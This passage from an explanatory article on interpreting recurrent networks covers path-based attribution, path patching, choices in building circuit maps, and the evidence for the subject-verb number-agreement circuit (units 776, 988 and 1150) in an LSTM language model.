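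Rerunning the network gives all four gate values in the table exactly, but it does not remove the interaction. More runs cannot determine whether the 0.280 belongs to G's direct path or to the path through R.

### The chain rule as a sum over paths

For very small changes, the interaction disappears and there is only one way to divide an effect among paths. Let $z_{k,t}$ be the $k$-th number in a layer's state at step $t$, counting outputs and cell states separately. By the chain rule, the derivative of target $i$ with respect to source $j$ two steps earlier is a sum over every number $k$ at the step between. Each term describes one path, from $j$ to $k$ and then from $k$ to $i$. At a lag of three, one factor in each term covers two steps, so we can expand it in the same way. Repeating this until every factor covers a single step gives, for a lag of $L$,

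$$
\frac{\partial z_{i,t}}{\partial z_{j,t-L}} = \sum_{k_1,\dots,k_{L-1}}\; \prod_{m=1}^{L} \frac{\partial z_{k_m,\,t-L+m}}{\partial z_{k_{m-1},\,t-L+m-1}}, \qquad k_0=j,\; k_L=i.
$$

The influence of a path is the product of the derivatives along it, and the influences of all paths add up to the total derivative. Lu and colleagues state this rule for any network without loops, including an unrolled LSTM. They argue that any natural way of dividing influence among paths should add up like this.

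In the linear example, the derivatives are the weights, so the decomposition also holds for large changes. Six paths lead from G to M at lag 3.

| What happens at each of the three steps | Product of weights | Effect on M |
|---|---|---|
| G keeps it, G keeps it, G writes to M | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.128 |
| G keeps it, G writes to M, M keeps it | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.144 |
| G writes to M, M keeps it, M keeps it | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.162 |
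| G keeps it, G writes to R, R writes to M | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.120 |
| G writes to R, R keeps it, R writes to M | 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.3 | 0.105 |
| G writes to R, R writes to M, M keeps it | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.9 | 0.135 |

The paths that avoid R add up to 0.434, and the paths through R add up to 0.360.

The decomposition is much less useful in the gate example. With both signals on, the derivative along each path is 0.035, for a total of 0.071, but switching G off changes the gate by 0.482. Saturation again makes the derivatives small. Averaging them over the change from off to on, as integrated gradients do, restores the correct total.

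To average a path's influence over sentences, one has to multiply the derivatives along the path within each sentence and then average the products. Suppose the link from G to R has a derivative of 1 in singular sentences and 0 in plural ones, while the link from R to M has a derivative of 0 in singular sentences and 1 in plural ones. Each link averages 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives a path influence of 0.25. But the true influence is zero, because one of the two derivatives is 0 in every sentence.

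### How fast the paths multiply

The linear example has only 55 paths from G to M at lag 10, because signals move from G to R to M and never back. In an LSTM layer, a signal can go from any unit to any unit in one step, including back to the same unit. A path at lag $L$ can therefore pass through any of the $n$ units at each of the $L-1$ steps in between, which makes $n^{L-1}$ paths. If our three units were fully connected, there would be 19,683 paths at lag 10. In a layer of 650 units there would be about $2\times10^{25}$, even if we counted only one route for each link.

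Computing the total still takes little computation, because multiplying Jacobians adds up all these paths without listing them. The same calculation sums only the paths that avoid R if we set every entry in R's rows and columns to zero in each one-step Jacobian. In the linear example this gives 0.434, and subtracting it from 0.794 gives the influence that passes through R. In an LSTM, we have to zero the rows and columns for both R's output and its cell state.

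This takes one extra backward pass per candidate mediator, so about 650 passes are enough to rank every unit in a layer by how much of the influence on one target passes through it. The ranking doesn't show the order in which the signal passes through several mediators, and it can miss units that hold a saturated gate open. Finding the routes requires reducing the number of paths in some other way.

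### Merging paths and refining one at a time

Lu and colleagues treat each gate of a whole layer as one node. This greatly reduces the number of paths, but the number still grows exponentially. Merging units also hides which ones carry the signal and allows paths to cancel. If a path through one unit contributes 0.4 and a path through another contributes −0.4, the merged path has zero influence.

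To recover some of the detail, Lu and colleagues take the merged path with the most influence and split it into single units, but only where the signal stays in the second layer's cell states. Each cell state there passes directly only to its own next value, so the 650 units give 650 paths, whatever the lag.

This identifies the units that store the signal, but not which first-layer units delivered it to them. The connections between layers are dense, so splitting them would produce far more paths, and Lu and colleagues left that for later work. The search can also miss strong unit-level paths if they cancel out within a merged path, which then looks weak.

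### Path patching

Path patching makes full-sized changes along chosen paths and leaves other paths unchanged. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced it for GPT-2 small, whose attention heads move information between words. To measure the effect of one head on another, the researchers gave the sending head its value from a different sentence, froze all the other heads at their original values, and recorded the receiving head's resulting value. They then ran the model on the original sentence again, replaced only the receiving head's value with the recorded one, and measured how the output changed.

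Freezing the other heads removes every path through them. But the experimenters let the feed-forward layers, the network's other main components, respond to the change, so the direct effect includes any signal that passed through a feed-forward layer on its way from one head to the other.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. They rewrite the network so that each path from the input has its own copy of the input. For example, take a network that computes $f_1(f_0(x)+x) + f_0(x) + x$. It has four paths, so the rewritten version is

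$$
f_1\big(f_0(x_3)+x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.
$$

If all four copies are equal, the output matches the original. To test the claim that the path through both $f_0$ and $f_1$ does not matter, one replaces $x_3$ with a different input and leaves the other copies unchanged. The copies also solve the recanting witness problem, since a component can have different values on different paths. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that the result is exactly Pearl's path-specific effect for a system with no randomness.

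They score a set of paths by the proportion explained. They feed the original input to the paths that supposedly matter and a different input to all the rest, and measure how much the output changes. They divide this by the change when every path receives the different input, then subtract the result from one. A set of paths that fully preserves the output scores 100%.

They tried this on a small two-layer transformer that had learned to repeat sequences. If a text mentions "Nathan", such a model is likely to follow a later "N" with "athan". An earlier account explained this with one attention head that records which token came before each token, and another that uses this record to find what to copy. For one example sentence, that account comes to 15 paths, and paths of this kind explained only 28.2% of the effect. Adding paths through other first-layer heads, longer stretches of preceding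 text and a general tendency to repeat earlier tokens raised this to 73.5%. The original account was right about the heads it named, but it left out routes that most of the effect depended on.

A high score can also mislead, because a set of paths can be sufficient without being complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compare this to a vote among identical voters, where any majority is enough to predict the result. They warn that several signals feeding a saturating function like $\sigma$ will have nearly the same problem. In our gate example, when only G's direct path keeps its original input, the gate falls from 0.982 to 0.881. This is a drop of 0.101 out of a possible 0.482, so the direct path explains 79% of the effect. The path through R also explains 79%, so a researcher who tested only one path might miss the other.

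In an LSTM, giving every path its own copy would require an impractically large number of copies. Many of them would receive the same inputs and therefore have identical values, so a program can compute each distinct version of a unit once. This is manageable when the hypothesis divides paths into a few broad groups, such as those that pass through R and those that don't. It takes a lot of computation when the hypothesis involves many separate unit-level paths.

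Attribution patching uses gradients to approximate the effect of patching with less compute. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability methods, says the estimate takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Edge attribution patching ranks the connections between components in the same way. Both methods assume that effects are linear, so they will underestimate a connection into a saturated forget gate. A later version uses integrated gradients instead, which makes the resulting circuits more faithful to the original network.

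### Letting one unit respond at each step

Within a single LSTM layer, we can isolate one path more simply. A path visits exactly one unit at each step, so we let only that unit respond and restore every other unit to its baseline output and cell state. No unit needs two values, because only one unit changes at each step. To follow the signal from G to R and then into M's memory, we let R respond at step 1 and M at steps 2 and 3. In the linear example, this gives the 0.135 in the table.

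Each test is a full-sized intervention, so it avoids the errors of a derivative-based estimate. But every path needs a separate run, so one can test only a small number of them. Keeping only the few units that respond most strongly at each step reduces the number of runs. However, this can drop a unit that responds weakly at first but feeds a long-lasting memory.

The method also combines the effects of all routes within a link. If R both opens M's input gate and raises M's update candidate, one run gives only their combined effect. Separating them takes further runs that each change only one of M's four entry points.

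Interactions between paths cause the largest errors. If we silence G in the gate example and let either of its two paths respond alone, the gate falls by 0.101. If we let both respond in the same run, it falls by the full 0.482. Paths that end at the same gate, like units that make up for one another, need testing together as well as separately.

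## Turning pairwise measurements into a circuit map

Gradients and interventions give one number for each combination of source unit, target unit and pair of time steps. A layer of 650 units has 422,500 pairs of units, counting each unit's influence on itself, and a 20-word sentence has 190 pairs of an earlier and a later word. That makes about 80 million numbers for a single sentence, even without separate numbers for outputs and cell states. To get a circuit map from them, a researcher has to choose how to combine them across sentences and time steps and which connections are strong enough to draw, and each choice can change the map.

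### Lining up sentences by event

The verb is the third word of "the boy greets the guy" and the sixth word of "the boy near the car greets the guy". Averaging across sentences at word 3 would therefore mix a verb with the preposition "near". It makes more sense to align the sentences by event, so that subjects line up with subjects and verbs with verbs.

In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) use a schema to combine influence scores in transformers across sentences of different lengths. A schema is a list of roles that occur in the same order in every input. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", "war" has the role of subject. The two-word phrase "Black Plague" has the same role in another sentence. They add up the influence scores within each role, then average over sentences.

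The distance between two events in an LSTM can vary from sentence to sentence, even after the events are lined up. The subject and verb are one step apart in the first sentence above and four steps apart in the second, so the signal in the second has more time to fade or pass through other units. It is therefore better to average sentences with different distances separately.

Averaging within one condition, such as singular subjects only, keeps influences with opposite signs in different conditions from cancelling. But influences can also cancel between positions in the same sentence. Haklay and colleagues measured this in GPT-2 small, using the task with Mary, John and the apple. They ranked the model's connections by absolute influence at every position, then again after summing the signed influences across positions. Of the top 1% of connections in one ranking, 17.1% were missing from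 the top 1% of the other. When they changed only the sample of sentences, 3.9% were missing.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a milder effect in five models, where summing signed scores across positions preserved 87–93% of their total absolute size. The two results are compatible because cancellation in a few connections can reorder the top of a ranking while barely reducing the total.

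### Choosing a lag

At a lag of one step, every influence within a layer is direct, but an effect on a long-lasting memory may still be too small to notice. At long lags, most of what one measures may have passed through other units. One way to choose a lag is to ask how long the target unit can hold a signal. Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, estimate this from the unit's average forget gate, $\bar f$:

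$$
T = -\frac{1}{\ln \bar f}
$$

$T$ is the number of steps a stored value takes to shrink to about 37% of its original size. It is 9.5 steps for an average gate of 0.9 and about 99.5 steps for an average of 0.99.

The estimate ignores any signal that leaves through the unit's output and comes back through other units. The average also doesn't show when the unit forgets. A forget gate that stays at 1 for nine steps and drops to 0 at the tenth has an average of 0.9, but the unit keeps its entire stored value until the tenth step erases it.

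Chien and colleagues gave their model two different openings followed by the same text, and timed how long each unit's values took to converge. This timescale includes the effect of signals that come back through other units, but it depends on the text. The model's two number units had timescales of only about three words, although they can hold a subject's number across a longer phrase. This is probably because the shared text began after ", and", where a new clause often brings a new subject. When the researchers used a full stop instead, most units had timescales near zero. It is therefore safer to choose the lag from sentences that require the memory in question than from a unit's average timescale.

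### Thresholds and random groups

If a researcher draws every connection with an influence above 0.50, the map includes a connection at 0.51 and omits one at 0.49, although a new sample of sentences might easily reverse their order. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) describes how this kind of selection can amplify small fluctuations in the scores into large differences in the circuit.

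*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested how much a map depends on such choices by mapping the same task in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of settings, including the threshold, the type of ablation and the measure of success. Every setting came from a published method. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. For the median pair of circuits, only 4% of the connections found in either one were in both. About 48% of the circuits lay mainly in the model's early layers and 44% mainly in its late layers.

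This is a single preprint about one transformer and one task, and LSTM maps may be more or less stable. But varying the settings takes little extra work once the influences have been measured, and a connection that appears at only one threshold deserves less confidence.

A threshold also needs a baseline, because even unimportant connections have some influence. If 1% of the unimportant ones exceed the threshold by chance, a layer of 650 units could produce about 4,200 false connections at each lag. It is easier to test a whole group of units by ablating it, ablating random groups of the same size, and counting how often the chosen group has the larger effect.

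*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turns counts like this into formal tests. If the chosen group had a larger effect than only 90% of random groups, it would beat all 29 randomly drawn groups with a probability of $0.9^{29}$, or 4.7%. Winning all 29 comparisons is therefore enough, at the usual 5% level, to conclude that the group beats more than 90% of random groups.

The groups have to be the same size, because mixing sizes can reverse the result, as it did in Mahale's experiment. Mahale gave each circuit a short description based on its size and the layers it mainly used, then counted how often two descriptions differed. With all sizes pooled, descriptions differed in 73% of pairs of discovered circuits and 68% of pairs of random ones. Among circuits of equal size, the figures were 27% for discovered circuits and 42% for random ones. Pooling made random circuits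 look stable because those with 1,000 or more connections touched every component of the model and so all got the same description.

Random control groups are worth matching on activity as well as size. If most units in a layer are nearly silent, a group of active units will have a larger effect than random groups, whatever its function. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) uses a more specific control. Its network, which has no gates, jumps between two clusters of states, and a few "kick neurons" appear to trigger the jumps. Other groups of neurons build up random input and pass it to the kick neurons. Silencing the kick neurons, or the input they receive from these groups, stopped the jumps, but the same intervention on neurons outside the groups did not.

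### One map or a map for each moment

A circuit map can cover the whole sequence, with one arrow for each connection however its influence varies over time, or it can show each moment, with separate arrows at each step or event. The recurrent weights can give only a single map for the whole sequence, because they don't change from step to step. The averaged Jacobian that Lueckmann and colleagues used for the simulated zebrafish also gives a single map.

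A single map of the whole sequence can contain routes that no signal takes. Suppose unit B influences unit C only at the subject of a sentence, and unit A influences B only at the verb, which comes later. The map has arrows from A to B and from B to C, which look like a route from A to C even though B influences C before anything from A arrives. Separate maps for the subject and the verb would make the order clear.

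Brief influences can also disappear from a single map. An influence of 0.8 at only one of a sentence's 19 transitions averages 0.042, which ranks below a steady influence of 0.05. Haklay and colleagues also looked for this problem by ranking connections by their strongest position instead of their total over all positions. This changed 17.5% of the top 1% of connections, compared with a 3.6% change between samples of sentences. On another task, where GPT-2 small completes a year in a sentence about a war, position-specific circuits had orders of magnitude fewer connections than ordinary ones and reproduced the model's behaviour about as well.

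Drawing a separate map for each moment divides the same data among many more arrows, so each estimate is noisier and more false connections pass the threshold. For a sentence with a subject and a distant verb, three maps may be enough: one at the subject, one for the words between, and one at the verb.

### Controllers and integrators in a language model

Chien and colleagues built a whole-sequence map from the second-layer weights of their word-level language model. They first measured unit timescales on 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina*, replacing each sentence's opening with 30 random passages, one at a time. A unit's timescale is the number of words it takes for the difference between the original and altered runs to halve.

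Timescales could be fitted for 635 of the 650 units. About 70% had timescales under three words, and about 13% had timescales over seven. Timescales measured on Wikipedia text were similar, with a correlation of 0.82. The unit that tracks sentence structure had a timescale of about seven words and more strong outgoing connections than any other unit.

To build the graph, Chien and colleagues kept the 258 largest weights into the layer's input and forget gates. They then looked for a densely connected core by repeatedly deleting every unit with fewer than a chosen number of connections to the remaining units. Five was the highest threshold that left any units. It left nine, which they tentatively call controllers.

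The ten integrators were identified differently, by comparing each unit's whole pattern of outgoing weights with those of the other units. The integrators have long timescales and patterns close to the layer's average, while the controllers' patterns are unusual. A character-level LSTM also had a core of controllers, but no similar group of integrators.

The group ablations described earlier give much stronger results for the controllers than for the integrators. Over all words, removing the controllers did more harm than removing random units, and the difference was 4.85 times the typical variation between batches of 1,000 words. At the last word of a sentence, removing the integrators also did more harm than removing random units, but the difference was only 0.34 times that variation.

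These ablations measure only the causal effect of each group on the model's predictions. The timescale experiment also measures causal effects, by changing the earlier words and recording how each unit responds. Neither experiment tests the arrows between units, which come from the weights alone. Testing whether the controllers control other units' gates would require silencing a controller and recording the gates it connects to.

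### Following information from step to step

*Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations* (Hintze, Najam and Schossau, 2025) tracks where small networks store information at each step. Hintze and colleagues trained LSTMs, gated recurrent unit networks (GRUs) and recurrent networks without gates, each with 12 units. In one task, the network receives three binary signals and has to report them after a delay. In the other, it receives a moving block as input and later has to report the block's size, direction and brightness. They trained 20 networks of each type for each task and delay setting, and kept only those with at least 98% accuracy.

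Their method uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a set of units $Y_R$, with the remaining units in $Y_0$, they calculate

$$
I_R = H(X_{\text{in}};\, X_{\text{out}};\, Y_R \mid Y_0).
$$

Hintze and colleagues measure the information that the network's input, its output and the units in $Y_R$ share, and that the remaining units do not contain. Testing every subset of the 12 units would take 4,096 calculations, so they start with all 12 in $Y_R$ and repeatedly remove the unit whose removal loses the least information. A unit's score is the total information lost by the time it is removed. The scores therefore rank the units but do not divide the information among them.

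Repeating this at every step gave a map for each moment. In the LSTMs and GRUs, information about a signal settled in particular units within about three steps and then mostly stayed there. In the plain networks, it moved from unit to unit, most clearly in those trained with one fixed delay. Plain networks trained with random delays of one to five steps kept information in place much as the LSTMs did.

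For these LSTMs, then, a single map would fairly summarize where the network stores each signal once it has settled. It would be misleading for a plain network in which the information keeps moving. But the LSTMs had only 12 units and simple tasks, and a language model has to replace what it stores far more often. Even in these small networks, information about one signal was usually spread over several units, and some units carried information about more than one.

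Mutual information measures association, so Hintze and colleagues zeroed groups of the units it picked out to test whether they affected the network's answers. Zeroing the units that ranked highest for one signal hurt the network's report of that signal more than its reports of the others. This is causal evidence that those groups carry information the network's answers depend on.

But they zeroed units only at the step when all the inputs had arrived, so the maps for other steps still show only association. The maps also don't show which unit passed information to which. If units 3 and 5 both contain a signal at one step and unit 7 contains it at the next, either or both could have supplied it. Someone would have to ablate or patch units 3 and 5 to find out.

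### Ablation and Jacobians along the network's run

A third approach maps the connections between units separately at each time step. *Time-Resolved Circuit Discovery in RNNs via Windowed Causal Interventions and Local Linearization*, listed at NeurIPS 2025, combines two of the methods described earlier. It ablates units during chosen time windows to find which ones the task depends on, then computes Jacobians along the network's actual sequence of states to estimate the connections at each step. A related project, *MechInterp for Recurrent Computation*, is listed at ICML 2026. The claims about both come from abstracts, which give no accuracy figures or network sizes.

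The 2025 work began with two tasks whose mechanisms were already known. The first used a ring attractor, a network whose units form a circle and store a direction as the position of a bump of activity. According to the abstract, the method recovered the circuits that hold the bump still, move it gradually or make it jump. The second was a hidden Markov task, in which the network has to infer a changing state it cannot observe directly. The hidden state could be decoded as well from the units the method selected as from the full network. This shows that the selected units contain enough information to decode the state, but other units could contain it too, so the circuit may be incomplete.

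The clearest case for separate maps comes from a third task, in which a network stored a value, switched it when necessary and responded differently depending on the context. Like most real neurons, each unit could excite other units or inhibit them, but not both. When the context changed, the memory circuit stayed the same, while the connections of a separate gating circuit changed. A single map would average the gating circuit's different arrangements into one.

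The 2026 work reports high precision on synthetic tasks with known mechanisms. Precision is the proportion of selected units that belong to the circuit, so it can be high even if the method misses many others. The work also covers networks trained with anatomical constraints on the Allen Institute's Visual Behavior dataset of mouse recordings. It found that units representing VIP cells, a type of inhibitory neuron, help these networks process unexpected stimuli, with effects at particular moments that static analyses missed. The true circuit is unknown in this case, and the ablations can establish the units' role only in the trained network, which may differ from the role of VIP cells in mice.

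Neither abstract mentions LSTMs, where ablation and the Jacobian could give conflicting results when a forget gate is saturated. If one unit holds another unit's forget gate near 1, ablating the first unit could show that the task depends on it, even though the Jacobian value for its connection to that gate is near zero. The resulting map would include the first unit but omit its connection to the unit whose memory it preserves.

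## The number-agreement circuit in an LSTM language model

Researchers have used ablation, weights and gradients to trace subject-verb agreement in one two-layer LSTM language model, which Chien and colleagues also studied. Kristina Gulordava and colleagues trained the model to predict the next word on about 80 million words of English Wikipedia, with no special training on agreement. Its first layer contains units 1 to 650, and its second contains units 651 to 1,300. Several groups have tested this model on the same sentences, so we can check their results against each other.

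### Finding two number units by ablation

Lakretz and colleagues gave the model the beginning of a sentence, such as "the boys near the car", and compared the probabilities of "greet" and "greets" as the next word. They counted the model as right when the correct form was more probable, so guessing would score 50%. They used seven sentence types, with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. The simplest type was "the boy greets the guy". In the others, adverbs, a name or a phrase with a second noun came between the subject and the verb. Linguists call the second noun an attractor if it differs in number from the subject, because it tends to make the verb agree with it instead.

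They then set each of the 1,300 units to zero throughout the sentence, one at a time, and measured accuracy again. Two units in the second layer stood out. A dash in the table marks a drop of less than 10%.

| Sentence | Full model | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2% | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
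| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |

Removing unit 776 hurt accuracy only for plural subjects, and removing unit 988 hurt it only for singular ones, so Lakretz and colleagues named them the plural unit and the singular unit. Removing any other single unit did not consistently reduce accuracy to around chance in sentences with an attractor.

On a set of natural sentences, removing the plural unit lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing the singular unit had no similar effect. Someone who tested only natural text might have missed the singular unit, 988.

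### How the two units store a number

At the subject, a number unit's forget gate closes, which clears the old cell state. Its input gate opens if the subject has the number that the unit tracks, so unit 988 stores a new value after "boy" and unit 776 does so after "boys". Over the next few words, the forget gate stays close to 1 and the input gate close to 0, which prevents "car" from overwriting the subject's number. The output gate opens at the last word before the verb, when the model predicts the verb's form.

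Both units store their number as a negative value. After a singular subject, the cell state of unit 988 is below −1 when the model predicts the verb. The unit's weights to singular verb forms are also negative, so the product is positive and raises those verbs' scores.

The real gates follow this scheme, except that the input gate is still partly open at the word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns such as "car owners", where the second noun carries the number.

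### A unit that follows sentence structure

To keep the input gate closed from "near" until the verb, the network needs some record of where it is in the sentence. Lakretz and colleagues looked for this record by trying to decode syntactic depth, the number of phrases that have begun but not yet ended at a given word. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the depth is 1 at "Ten", 6 at "teachers" and 2 at "are".

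Depth usually increases with a word's position, so a unit that merely counts words could appear to track depth. To avoid this, the researchers chose 4,033 words from 1,303 sentences so that depth and position were uncorrelated. A linear regression on the outputs of all the units accounted for 85% of the variation in depth. A few units had regression weights more than three standard deviations from the average.

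A large regression weight shows that a unit's activity correlates with depth, but not that the network uses that activity. The researchers therefore ablated these syntax units together and compared the damage with that from ablating 1,000 random groups of the same size. Ablating the syntax units did significantly more damage in natural sentences ($p = 0.024$) and in three of the four kinds of constructed sentence with an attractor. The exception was "the boys near the car greet", which narrowly missed the usual significance threshold ($p = 0.052$).

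The activity of unit 1150, one of the syntax units, rises from the subject until its verb and then drops abruptly, even when a relative clause puts another verb between them. The other syntax units have no easily interpretable pattern and no clear connections to the number units.

The weights from 1150 to the number units are extreme compared with the other weights into the same gates:

| Target | z-score of the weight to the forget gate | z-score of the weight to the input gate |
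|---|---|---|
| Plural unit, 776 | 8.1 | −16.2 |
| Singular unit, 988 | 11.2 | −7.2 |

While unit 1150's output is positive, these weights push the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, so the number units keep what they have stored. When its output turns negative at the end of the dependency, the same weights push the forget gates towards 0 and the input gates towards 1. Lakretz and colleagues call these signals a "remember flag" and an "update flag".

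The evidence for this part of the circuit is weaker than the evidence for the two number units. The z-scores show that 1150's weights are unusually large, but not how much the gate values would change without it. The group ablation removed several units at once and measured the choice of verb instead of the gates. Lakretz and colleagues also removed each of the 1,300 units on its own, and 1150 wasn't among those that stood out. If it alone protected the stored number, removing it should have hurt performance about as much as removing the number units. Other units may keep the gate values stable when 1150 is removed, or its influence may be smaller than its weights suggest.

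A direct test would change unit 1150's output only where it enters the gates of units 776 and 988, and measure the effect on those gates and on the verb. Future work could also investigate what opens the output gates just before the verb, since Lakretz and colleagues examined only the weights to the forget and input gates.

### Following the subject's number along gradient paths

Lu and colleagues used gradients on the same model and sentences. They measured how much the subject's number adds to the difference between the correct verb's score and the wrong verb's score, then divided this attribution among their merged paths.

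The same route, which Lu and colleagues call the primary path, had the largest positive attribution in every sentence type. The signal enters the first layer through the update candidate and passes through that layer's cell state and output to the second layer's update candidate. It then stays in the second layer's cell state until the word before the verb, when that layer's output carries it to the verb scores.

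As sentences get longer and the number of paths grows, the primary path's share of the positive attribution falls.

| Sentence type | Number of paths | Share, singular subject | Share, plural subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 16 | 47% | 33% |
| The boy near the car greets | 6,946 | 10% | 5% |
| The boy near the car kindly greets | 41,561 | 7% | 3% |

A share of 3% is more than a thousand times what each path would get from an equal split among all 41,561, but it leaves 97% of the positive attribution on other paths. Lu and colleagues call the contribution of those other paths insignificant. These shares can't establish that, because they don't show how much of the remaining positive attribution the negative paths cancel.

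The primary path is also less dominant for plural subjects than for singular ones. Lu and colleagues estimated how often it has a higher attribution than a randomly chosen path in a randomly chosen sentence. It practically always did with singular subjects, but did so 91–93% of the time with plural subjects, so in some plural sentences many other paths must have had higher attributions.

When Lu and colleagues split the path into single units in the second layer's cell states, the two with the largest attributions were units 776 and 988, which Lakretz and colleagues had already found. Lu and colleagues call them 125 and 337 because they number the second layer's units from zero. The gradient search didn't use the ablation results, so this is good evidence that these units matter.

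### Keeping only the chosen path

Lu and colleagues also tested the primary path by intervening on it. To keep only the subject's path, they let both layers' update candidates respond normally at the subject and fixed all other gates and candidates at their averages over many sentences. To remove the subject's path, they fixed only the update candidates at the subject and let the rest of the network run normally. They did the same for the second noun.

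| What the network keeps | Boy, car | Boy, cars | Boys, car | Boys, cars | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 95% | 74% | 80% | 97% | 87% |
| Only the subject's path | 71% | 75% | 69% | 68% | 70% |
| Everything except the subject's path | 77% | 36% | 24% | 66% | 51% |
| Only the second noun's path | 77% | 40% | 18% | 58% | 48% |
| Everything except the second noun's path | 95% | 94% | 92% | 91% | 93% |

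With only the subject's path, the model keeps slightly over half of its advantage over guessing, so the path is important but is not the whole mechanism. Without the path, mean accuracy is close to 50%, which Lu and colleagues describe as close to random guessing. But the separate columns suggest that the model is often following the nearer noun rather than guessing, since it is mostly right when the two nouns have the same number and mostly wrong when they differ.

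The test gives little evidence about what controls the gates. All the sentences in the table have the same word order. If Lu and colleagues averaged each gate separately at each position, as their notation suggests, the average forget gate would already be open at the right words. The number units could then retain the number through the phrase even though no unit was controlling the gates during the test. Fixing the gates also stops the number units from opening their input gates for only one number, which may explain part of the drop from 87% to 70%.

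The test also keeps or fixes the candidates of whole layers, so it doesn't show that units 776 and 988 alone are enough. The full model's accuracy is 87%, while Lakretz and colleagues reported an average of about 94% for these four combinations using the same model and sentence sets. It is therefore safer to compare the rows of this table with each other than with the earlier results.

### Whether each unit serves only one number

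Lu and colleagues disagree with Lakretz and colleagues that the two units each specialize in one grammatical number. In the gradient analysis, each unit had a higher attribution than a randomly chosen unit at least 97% of the time, for both singular and plural subjects. Lu and colleagues suggest that the units look specialized under ablation because ablation sets them to zero as a neutral value, when the network may represent a neutral number differently.

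The choice of baseline could explain the whole disagreement. Suppose unit 776 outputs −0.8 after a plural subject and 0 after a singular one, and every 0.1 below zero adds 0.5 to the plural verb's lead over the singular verb. Lu and colleagues compare each noun with a midpoint between its singular and plural forms, for which the unit might output −0.4.

| | Plural subject | Singular subject |
|---|---|---|
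| Output of unit 776 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Correct verb's loss when the output is set to 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Correct verb's gain compared with the midpoint | 2 | 2 |

Ablating the unit has no effect after a singular subject because its output is already zero. But compared with the midpoint, zero output reduces support for the plural verb, which helps the singular one. Both measurements are correct, even though the unit appears to contribute to agreement only for plural subjects by the first and for both numbers by the second.

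The real units seem to work roughly like this. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, the 2021 follow-up by Lakretz and colleagues, describes the English units as "uni-polar", meaning that each specializes in one grammatical number.

De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) ran a further test in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*. They trained a search to find a small set of units and replacement values that would switch the verb's number, rather than setting units to zero. When they applied the replacements at every word, the switch worked in 99.3% of test sentences and took only three or four units. Unit 776 was in the set in all 25 runs and unit 988 in 44% of them, so the switch often didn't require 988.

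To switch the verb in one direction, the search set unit 776 to −1.00 and unit 988 to 0.19. To switch it in the other, it set 988 to −1.00 and 776 to 0.52. These values fit a pair of units that each signal one grammatical number with a strongly negative output. They also give some support to the criticism of zero as a neutral value, since 0.52 is well above zero. But the search looked for the values that change the verb most effectively, and those may be more extreme than a neutral value.

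### Which number the model falls back on

It is less clear what the network does when neither unit sends a signal. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that it defaults to plural verbs, because forms like "greet" are more common in English than forms like "greets". This would explain why the full model performs worse on "the boy near the cars" than on "the boys near the car".

Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, reached the opposite conclusion from the same model and sentences. Their method splits each cell state and output into a part from a chosen word and a part from everything else. Plural verbs depended strongly on the subject, but singular verbs did not. The researchers concluded that singular is the default, contained in the network's fixed weights.

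The ablation results are mixed on whether the LSTM defaults to singular. Removing the plural unit lowers accuracy on "the boys near the cars" from 99.0% to 78.3%, while removing the singular unit barely affects accuracy on "the boy near the car". This favours a singular default, because accuracy depends on the number unit only in the plural sentence, even though the second noun agrees with the subject in both. But in sentences such as "the boy openly and deliberately greets the guy", removing the singular unit lowers accuracy from 98.7% to 82%, and removing the plural unit has a similar effect on the plural version, lowering accuracy from 99.3% to 79.2%. Any singular default is also too weak to replace the singular unit when the subject is singular and the second noun is plural, since accuracy falls to 54.2% without that unit.

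### Whether the units matter when subject and verb are close

Lakretz and colleagues call 776 and 988 long-range units because removing either one does not noticeably hurt accuracy on "the boy greets", "the boy probably greets" or "the boy most probably greets". They argue that other units handle agreement over these short distances. To test this, they trained a linear classifier to predict the subject's number from the other units' activity at the subject, then applied it at later words. It worked up to the word before the second noun. At an attractor, its predictions reversed because the other units now encoded the number of the latest noun.

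They found ten such short-range units in the second layer. Removing all ten lowered accuracy on the easier sentences more than removing random groups of ten did ($p < 0.01$).

According to Lu and colleagues, units 776 and 988 are the only important units at short range too. Both have high attributions in "the boy greets". They argue that ablation missed this because it is an association-based method, but ablation is an intervention, so that can't be the reason. A better explanation is that Lakretz and colleagues measured accuracy. The full model gets 100% of the simplest sentences right, and accuracy falls only if the wrong verb overtakes the correct one. If the correct verb leads by 6 and a number unit provides 2 of that, removing the unit leaves a lead of 4 and causes no errors. The gradient analysis measures the lead itself, so it would detect the unit's contribution.

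This explains how the two long-range units can contribute at short range without being necessary there, but it doesn't support the claim that they are the *only* important units. The group ablation is direct evidence against that claim, and Lu and colleagues published rankings for just these two units.

The two groups also explain the model's mistakes differently. Lakretz and colleagues observed that the number units nearly always favour the correct verb, even when the model chooses the wrong one. They suspect the short-range units cause the error by following the attractor. In the gradient analysis, however, the attractor's harmful influence also passes through units 776 and 988, although it is weaker than the subject's.

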